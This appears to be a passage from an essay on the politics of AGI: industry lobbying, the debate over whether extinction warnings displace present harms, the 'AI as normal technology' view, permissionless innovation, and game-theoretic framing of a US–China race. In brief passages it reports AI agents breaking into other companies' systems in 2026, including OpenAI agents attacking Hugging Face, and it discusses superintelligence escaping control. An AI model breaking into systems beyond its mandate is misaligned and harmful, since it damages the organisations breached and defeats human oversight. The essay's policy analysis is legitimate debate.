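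Political spending is tiny by comparison. Meta reported spending more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though much of that was on issues such as privacy and children's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. The larger sums were for elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 to support candidates friendly to the industry. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Together, the two election efforts equal about 0.03 percent of the four companies' planned investment.

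Political scientists have long wondered why companies spend so little on politics if money can buy political influence. One answer is that campaign money buys less than people think. Another is that a small amount, spent visibly on one race, can influence politicians who never receive any. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a state bill on the safety of frontier models and was running for Congress. Whether Bores won or lost, legislators elsewhere who were considering similar bills could see that they might be targeted too. This would count as power under Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition, since the threat was public and its purpose was clear.

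The industry isn't united, however. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards (separate from the British polling firm Public First). One could see this as Anthropic seeking rules that would burden its competitors more. Either way, politicians who want to regulate AI can now receive industry money, though they may also lose some.

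The clearest attempt to produce a non-decision came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal rules in their place. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would cripple American companies. That is a serious argument for a single national law, but it gives little support to having no law at all. In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. House leaders tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

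This record supports a weaker version of the thesis. AI companies and their investors had influence with the House leadership and the White House, and they nearly got what many of them wanted through a little-noticed clause in a budget bill of about a thousand pages. Once the clause attracted attention, almost every senator abandoned it. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025, though in a form much more acceptable to companies. Colorado, by contrast, repealed and replaced its pioneering AI law before it took effect. Rose attributes such reversals to the subject's complexity and a lack of expertise in government as well as to special interests. That seems right, since Colorado's legislators had struggled with the law from the day it passed.

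### Who gains, and who chose

Many economists would object that consumers gain more from new technology than the businesses that introduce it. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices.

With Nordhaus's figure, the firm in the worked example keeps 2.2 of society's 100 instead of 10. If it can still lose 20, it should stop at a risk of about 10%, very close to where society would. A firm that kept even less would be too cautious, and the public would miss technologies worth having. So the argument that companies take too much risk depends on their share of the losses being smaller than their share of the gains, which has to be shown for each technology. This is probably true of AGI, because the possible loss is far larger than any company's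 assets, and a system that could replace most employees might let its owner keep an unusually large share of the gains, unless competitors drove the price down.

An average can also hide large losses. The power loom made cloth cheaper for millions of people and ruined the handloom weavers, whose wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. The loom would count as a success by Nordhaus's calculation, and in the long run it was one, but the weavers bore the losses in the meantime. Acemoglu and Johnson's complaint is about people like them, and it is compatible with consumers gaining most of the total.

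The popularity of AI is harder to reconcile with the thesis, which describes managers forcing machines on a reluctant public. Nobody forced ChatGPT on its billion or more monthly users, such as students who ask it to explain calculus. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and that it had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

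The view that technology is imposed fits some workplaces better. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told his staff that he expected everyone to use AI, and that any team asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. His employees were in much the same position as Noble's machinists. Companies have also built AI into search engines and office software that people already used, so some of the recorded use began without users choosing it.

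People who freely choose to use a product aren't always glad it exists. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students what they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted about $59 to give it up alone, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. Many used TikTok mainly because others did. The same may be true of some AI products. An illustrator who dislikes image generators, for example, may use them because competitors do. But a chatbot that explains a medical letter is useful whether or not the neighbours have one, so the comparison doesn't apply to every use of AI.

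The billion users of today's chatbots are good evidence against the strong claim that the public would have refused them. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because chatbot subscriptions also fund its development. A customer who wants help with a tax form would have to avoid the leading developers altogether to find a company that promises to spend none of her money on building superintelligence.

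## The view that AGI already receives too much attention

Many people who share Noble's suspicion of powerful companies think the public hears too much about superintelligence. In September 2026, while Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for a slowdown, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) described talk of existential risk as "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harms AI already does. Lennard found the timing of the executives' calls suspicious because Americans of both parties were fighting data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

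Complaints like hers usually combine three claims: that AGI is too vague or distant to govern, that talk of catastrophe helps companies sell AI, and that it draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and job loss. Each could be true without the others. For example, someone could reject the first claim because they believe superintelligence is two years away, and still think executives mention it to raise money.

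### AGI as a way to end arguments

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, investigates how automated systems affect people. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, saying that they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They object mainly to technological determinism. In their view, people who assume that AGI is coming ask how to align it with human values and stop asking what kinds of AI anyone wants, who should develop them and under what constraints. Loi and colleagues would treat AGI as one possible outcome of policy, which governments can promote or avoid.

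Lazar and Pascal say much the same when they deny that AGI is inevitable. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is therefore compatible with the complaint that the public has hardly deliberated about AGI, because people can hear about AGI constantly without being told that they could refuse it.

Loi and colleagues also object to longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of present actions should dominate decisions. Suppose a research grant cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, and ten trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. By this calculation the grant saves an expected ten million lives, more than any hospital could. Loi and colleagues reply that the one in a million is a guess about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that the calculation leaves out dignity and rights. They think such calculations also favour dangers that are easy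 to model. One that is harder to model is that human rights violations might weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against a real existential threat. They consider this route to disaster about as plausible as misaligned AI.

This is a good criticism of longtermist arithmetic, but worry about AGI doesn't depend on it. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is about 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. The point about guesswork is harder to answer, since the right probability might be 0.01% or 20%. But a government without a reliable estimate has no more reason to assume the risk is tiny than to assume it is large.

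In a 2025 report the AI Now Institute, an American research group, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a technology will supposedly solve everything, its future benefits outweigh any objection to the harm it does now. The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's effects on the climate by arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI has the best chance of doing it. Earlier sellers of technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work. The institute also thinks that AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know a lot about what AI would do on a hospital ward, but forecasts of AGI tend to treat them as people who will be affected by it rather than as experts.

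AI Now groups Schmidt's promise that AGI will fix the climate with warnings that AGI may kill everyone because both make AI seem all-powerful. Only the promise, however, is a reason to tolerate present harms, such as today's emissions.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative to the idea of superintelligence comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay between a new ability and its economic effects, because someone has to turn the ability into a product, organisations have to rearrange their work around it, and regulators have to allow it. In a 2026 Persuasion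 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and is glad that people study them, but he expects the effects of AI to take decades.

On this view, AGI is the wrong event to prepare for. In *At a glance*, a collection of summaries of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects, and that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to inform policy.

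Narayanan and Kapoor, two leading sceptics of superintelligence, have changed their emphasis since 2025. They made their name with *AI Snake Oil*, a book and newsletter about harmful and dubious products already in use. After their 2025 essay became the most influential thing either had written, they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they would write less about present harms and more about the medium-term future, and they renamed the newsletter.

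A more important change came in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but not their view of danger, and in reply they distinguished the two more sharply. Companies adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise, but a criminal can use it to break into a hospital's computers without reorganising anything. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, for example by paying people who find security flaws, testing the defences of schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose strict limits on who may have powerful models, partly because models that anyone can download are only months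 behind the best.

In a July talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. This is a large exception, because Good predicted such self-improvement and Bengio fears it. Since the framework applies only if there is no discontinuity, it can't show that there won't be one.

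*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, a question that slow adoption would not settle.

### Vagueness and distance at the end of 2026

AGI is certainly poorly defined. AI Now's best example is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. But legislators can regulate AI development without defining AGI. The frontier AI laws in New York and California apply to companies with large revenues that train models using a lot of computing power. Vagueness is a more serious problem for Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, because someone would have to decide which machines it covered.

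AI Now also cited evidence that AGI was distant. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The institute pointed to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars and achieved little. It referred to scholars who argued that large models can't create anything, only reflect, compress and remix what people have made.

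The claim about remixing has held up poorly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs, which confirmed every step. In a letter reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he guided Claude to the right setting and that it then "far outpaced" him. So even if Claude was remixing existing work, remixing can produce a proof that mathematicians had long failed to find.

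The researchers in the 2025 survey may still have been right, because developers have done more than scale up the models of early 2025, and AGI requires much more than mathematics. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can check proofs, so a model can learn by practising on millions of problems, but nobody can mark a wedding plan as reliably. Yudkowsky expects these methods to work for anything that people can test conclusively, and he fears that this includes making AI better at making AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in August 2026 that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, but they had only two case studies, and such results soon become outdated.

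Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow economic effects has held up better. In May they could point to ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) said that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Narayanan and Kapoor had also warned readers in 2025 not to change their whole outlook because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing, and the same reasoning means that one proof needn't make the two abandon their own outlook.

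However, slow adoption of AI doesn't mean that AGI is distant. Electric light was on sale decades before most homes had it, and a dangerous machine could exist long before most offices had reorganized their work around AI. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge's announcement forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. That forecast was off by nine years, so the belief that AGI is too distant to govern is a poor reason to wait.

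### Catastrophe as a sales pitch

A warning that an AI might outwit humanity could also serve as an advertisement, because it implies that the AI is clever. A warning that a chemical plant might explode doesn't imply that its fertiliser is good. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* notes that Jacob Coxon gave his warning as he resigned from Anthropic, when the company was planning to go public that autumn at a projected valuation of $2 trillion. It adds that AI executives have often raised enormous sums soon after saying something frightening.

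Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Hubinger also said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which seems unlikely to appeal to prospective shareholders.

There is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he worked outside the technology industry. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or higher.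 The survey is enough to show that company publicists didn't invent the fear. Alexander is less careful when he says that Geoffrey Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton had worked at Google for about a decade before he left to give his warnings.

None of this answers Lennard, who says that the talk is convenient whatever the executives believe. Loi and colleagues explain that it might be convenient because profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so a company can worry about extinction in public without alarming its investors. That argument holds for the risk itself but not for the proposed remedies, since a pause in training or a ban on superintelligence would cost a frontier developer far more than an audit for racial bias. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings,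 though the fall may have had other causes.

The companies' conduct counts against them more than their warnings do. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic refused to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. A few weeks before the September warnings, Altman and Musk had attended a meeting in North Carolina where the American government urged other countries to take a "hands off" approach to regulating AI. Reuters observed that this approach largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted.

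The marketing explanation is more persuasive for companies that are behind. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that superintelligence was arriving. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* noted that Meta's own models were not leading the way there. Wang also doubted that humans could keep control of a mind a thousand times more capable than theirs, so even his statement was partly a warning.

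### Whether extinction displaces present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Homeowners insure against fire even though a leaking pipe is much more likely. But this argument doesn't show that people can attend to both present and future risks, and the editors worried that they can't.

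Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

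Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in Studies 1 and 3. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss, ratings of those harms should have been lower than in the control group.

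| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 (not significant) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

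Significance levels here are corrected for the number of hypotheses, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance and some would look true by chance alone. Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction to a distraction effect. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold, with a corrected P value of 0.051 against 0.05. Reading about existential risk may make harms such as hiring bias seem smaller. Study 3 didn't reproduce the fall, and any real drop among its participants was probably less than 0.2 points out of ten. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because participants each rated one immediate harm in Study 2 but several in Study 3.

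People in Study 3 also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely. Similarly, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study campaign messages, found that near-term harms raise concern more than extinction does.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the displacement claim "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than they support. The participants, from an online panel balanced for ideology and gender, read five headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of coverage. More important, participants could rate every problem nine out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and senators have limited time. Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term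 risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Concern about AGI is more likely to displace other issues among people who set agendas. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. In 2023, Heinrich was one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access to policymakers, but not that other issues lost attention. Only one of the nine forums was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The funder's other main causes include malaria and the welfare of farm animals, so the $336 million probably wouldn't have gone to fighting algorithmic discrimination otherwise.

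Britain provides better evidence of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Concern about serious risks did displace work on a present harm there, though the institute's new priorities were largely crime, cyberattacks and weapons rather than runaway AGI. In the United States, Colorado repealed an AI law aimed at algorithmic discrimination, while New York and California kept new laws aimed at catastrophic risk. Business opposition and the Colorado law's complexity explain the repeal well enough without concern about extinction, though someone who works on discrimination might understandably feel displaced.

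The autumn of 2026 was a natural test of whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, because those warnings had never been so prominent. Present harms stayed on the agenda. House leaders still spent time on electricity prices near data centres, and in October most voters were still hostile to politicians who wanted data centres nearby.

### Where the two camps want the same oversight

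Present and future harms can have the same causes. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* describes a race that is irresponsible as a whole, even though each company in it can consider itself responsible. A company that cuts short its tests for dangerous abilities in order to beat a rival has the same reason to cut short its tests of how a chatbot treats unhappy teenagers. Sharma and Monalisa add that governments, armies and universities increasingly depend on systems that the same few companies own. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving private companies this power whether or not AI causes extinction.

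Loi and colleagues doubt that the camps can have a genuine dialogue while longtermists rank extinction above every present harm. But people can support the same law for different reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report such incidents has important gaps, and cites a June breach of an Australian government health portal as another example of the risk of underreporting. A patient would want to know who had seen her records, somebody afraid of losing control of AI would want to know how the system got in, and both could find out from the same mandatory report.

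Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides support transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action on these measures. AlgorithmWatch wants companies and governments to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and to have robust safeguards for an uncertain future. All of these would give the public more information and some control over the companies, even if people disagree about when AGI will arrive.

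The camps disagree about what should happen if an audit finds that a model is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly strengthen society's defences. They fear that restrictions on models would escalate to licences for each release, and perhaps to limits on where researchers may travel. The Future of Life Institute would forbid some systems. Better security at hospitals and power stations would help against criminals with a powerful chatbot, but probably not against the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky describes.

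## The view that markets, governments and competition should set the course

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict limits on AI models because they expect other defences to work better. Many politicians, investors and free-market writers have a more basic objection. They think AGI needs no special public decision because people already decide about technology by choosing what to buy and whom to elect. In their view, a separate decision on AGI would mostly cause delay, which would lead to avoidable deaths and lost wealth and might let China take the lead.

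### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for decades that inventors shouldn't need permission to try new technologies. His *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, contrasts this view with the precautionary principle, whose supporters would hold an invention back until its developers prove that it won't cause harm. Supporters of permissionless innovation would let anyone try a new technology unless somebody can make "a compelling case" that it will seriously harm society, and would deal with other problems as they arise. In the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach.

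Because Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, someone who fears AGI could accept the rule and claim the exception. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or higher. Whether that makes a compelling case depends on how much proof the rule demands. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives a stricter version, which would let experiments go ahead unless the threat is concrete and near-term, and would use targeted laws for specific abuses. This version would rule out almost any advance limit on superintelligence, because nobody can demonstrate a concrete threat from a machine that doesn't exist yet. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) points out that neither supporters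 of permissionless innovation nor supporters of precaution have a widely shared definition of technological harm.

The investor Marc Andreessen was more aggressive in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He called the precautionary principle an enemy, listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, and cited Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has also promoted Thierer's argument that the big internet companies grew up in America because other regions reversed the rule "innovate first, regulate later".

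### Whether use amounts to consent

In a market, people can refuse a product without having to persuade anyone else. Television makers promoted 3D sets for years, then dropped them because too few people wanted them. Milton Friedman liked markets partly because each person can pick the colour of tie they want, whereas a vote gives everyone the majority's colour. A purchase is better evidence of what someone wants than a poll answer, because the buyer spends money.

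But AI, unlike a tie, affects many people who didn't buy it, including employees. If a hospital buys software that writes up patients' notes, the sale shows that its managers wanted it, but not whether its nurses do. A nurse who dislikes the software can resign, but that is much harder than cancelling a subscription. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues that worker and community groups need the resources to take part in key decisions that others now make.

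A sale can harm people who are not part of it, such as the neighbours of a data centre. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $30 to her, the company makes $2 of profit, and pollution and noise from the data centre's generators cost the neighbours $15. The sale goes ahead because the customer and the company gain $12 between them, but the overall result is a loss of $3. Economists call the neighbours' $15 loss an externality.

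Defenders of markets answer that the company can pay the neighbours. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), President Trump promised in September that technology companies would make "massive contributions" to the communities around data centres. With enough compensation, the neighbours may be glad to have a data centre nearby, and a town can bargain for that compensation if it has the power to refuse a permit.

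People can't bargain over the use of AI if they have no right to refuse it. A lender may use AI to judge a loan applicant who never agreed to it, though the applicant can at least try another lender. Nobody can move away from a superintelligence that has escaped control, and no company could compensate people for extinction. One person's use of a chatbot can't show that anyone else consents to that risk.

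### Learning by trial and correcting mistakes later

Thierer argues that people make a technology safe by using it. Planes, trains and cars were dangerous at first, and he says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that a strict precautionary principle would have banned all three. In *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (2022), he blames precaution for stunting learning in energy and transport.

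Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, apply the argument to proposals to pause AI. They write that people can design institutions only for a technology they understand, and come to understand it only by building and deploying it. They add that the catastrophes people predicted haven't happened. Frazier is the legal scholar who wants 100 citizens to choose constitutions for AI models, so someone can oppose a pause and still want the public to have a formal role.

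History supports this view up to a point. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people, officials grounded the fleet, investigators found metal fatigue, and engineers built safer aircraft. People learned a similar lesson, with much less harm, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. But learning from mistakes works only if people survive them. The safety record of today's models is weak evidence about superintelligence, just as ice holding an adult is weak evidence that it will hold a truck.

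Correcting mistakes later also takes a government that can act in time. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923, and public-health experts were warning about it by 1925, but the United States didn't finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, a society can easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

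Some people who want to regulate AI later have also tried to delay when regulation could begin. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold back from new AI rules, and the House's 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws for ten years followed much the same idea. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer warned that European regulation and excessive state rules might together hamper American innovators. He has a point about conflicting state laws. But someone who relies on elected governments to correct harms shouldn't stop most of them from doing so for a decade, especially if AGI may arrive in that time.

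### What delay costs

Thierer expects a precautionary approach to bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. Andreessen went further and wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

The possible loss of life from delaying AGI is large enough to take seriously. If AGI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, roughly 1,300 times as many. On these figures, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1,300, or about 0.075 percentage points.

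That threshold is low, but a delay wouldn't necessarily meet it. If engineers learned nothing about controlling AI during the year, the delay would lose the 6 million lives and gain nothing. So supporters of delay need to say what people would do with the extra time, and Andreessen needs to show that this work would achieve almost nothing. Many opponents of delay think it would make everyone less safe, because China would use the year to catch up.

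### The argument from China

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made this argument repeatedly in September 2026. On the 13th, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, he said that the heads of AI companies were free to slow down, but that Congress must not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium". Two days later, Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quoted him as saying that the companies could regulate themselves and that losing the lead would threaten the security of every American family. He still wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He also expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make commitments to each other, but he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI.

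The Trump administration holds the same view. "Who wins AI wins," Trump said on the day of Johnson's first interview. In October, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said Trump wanted to be sure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called AI leaders' warnings alarmist and said the people at the labs had to accept responsibility. Some Democrats also worry about losing to China. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century.

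This is a strong argument against a long moratorium that only the United States observes. It is weaker against a short slowdown, because Trump says that America has "a very big lead", and a country can give up part of a lead and still be ahead. It has little force against a slowdown that the United States and China both observe and can verify. It also does not establish who should decide, since voters can worry about China too.

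### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang use game theory to answer the China argument in their September 2026 essay on pacing AI. They see a race among American companies inside a race between the American and Chinese governments. The rivals in each race fear each other, and the companies cite China when they argue against binding rules at home. Many people assume such a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

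Landemore and Tang instead compare it to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

Some invented payoffs make the difference exact. Pacing here means slowing development enough to make it safe, and higher numbers are better.

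| Payoff to country A | Country B paces | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country A races | 3 | 2 |

If A is sure that B will pace, A should pace too, because 4 is better than 3. If A is sure that B will race, A should race, because 2 is better than 0. Usually A can't be sure. Let *q* be the chance that B paces. Pacing is then worth 4*q* on average, while racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Pacing is better when

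4*q* > *q* + 2,

which means a *q* above two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds the choices are equally good. At one half, racing pays 2.5 and pacing pays 2, so two countries that would both prefer a shared slowdown may race out of mistrust.

This is why Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness both sides believe. Inspections can raise *q* and also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If A could detect cheating early and recover some of the lost ground, raising its payoff from pacing alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one half.

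Now suppose that racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 2, and pacing is better only if

4*q* > 3*q* + 2,

which requires *q* to be greater than 2. No probability can be, so pacing is never better. Even if B were certain to pace, A would get 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. The countries would need a penalty for cheating, such as the loss of chip supplies, that brought the 5 below 4. Alternatively, each might hold back because it expected the other to retaliate in later years.

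The value of racing alone depends largely on how likely a country is to lose control of what it builds. Suppose a lone racer gets 6 if it keeps control and −4 if it loses control, and the other payoffs stay the same. With a 10% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 5 on average, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20%, the race becomes a stag hunt. At 30%, for example, racing alone is worth only 3 on average. People who disagree about which game America and China are playing may therefore just disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

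Governments act on the risk they perceive. A president who calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and thinks that whoever wins AI wins, will see a prisoner's dilemma however large the risk actually is. The executives who called for a slowdown are more like players in a stag hunt, since they said they would slow down along with others, but saying so doesn't commit them to doing it.

The evidence about China's willingness to limit AI is mixed. Since 2023 it has made companies register public chatbots with the authorities, so it is willing to restrain its developers, though mostly to control what people can read. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither probably had to give up anything he wanted. A better test would be a real concession, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre that trains frontier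 models.

### Wanting both leadership and oversight

Most Americans share Johnson's worry about China, but they also want more oversight than he does. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate, from 0 to 10, the importance of American leadership in AI and their concern about Chinese leadership. On each question, 72% answered 6 or higher, and 37% gave the importance of American leadership a 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

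In the same survey, RAND asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. Of the respondents, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Since 72% also gave leadership a 6 or higher, at least half of the respondents must have given that rating to both leadership and oversight.

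People could easily want both safer AI and a country that didn't fall behind, because nobody asked them to choose. When pollsters did ask people in France whether they would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safer AI, opinion split almost evenly.

RAND also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who cared more about monitoring leaned towards multinational partnerships and away from private firms, while those who worried more about China leaned towards the American government and private firms.

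### The White House Accord

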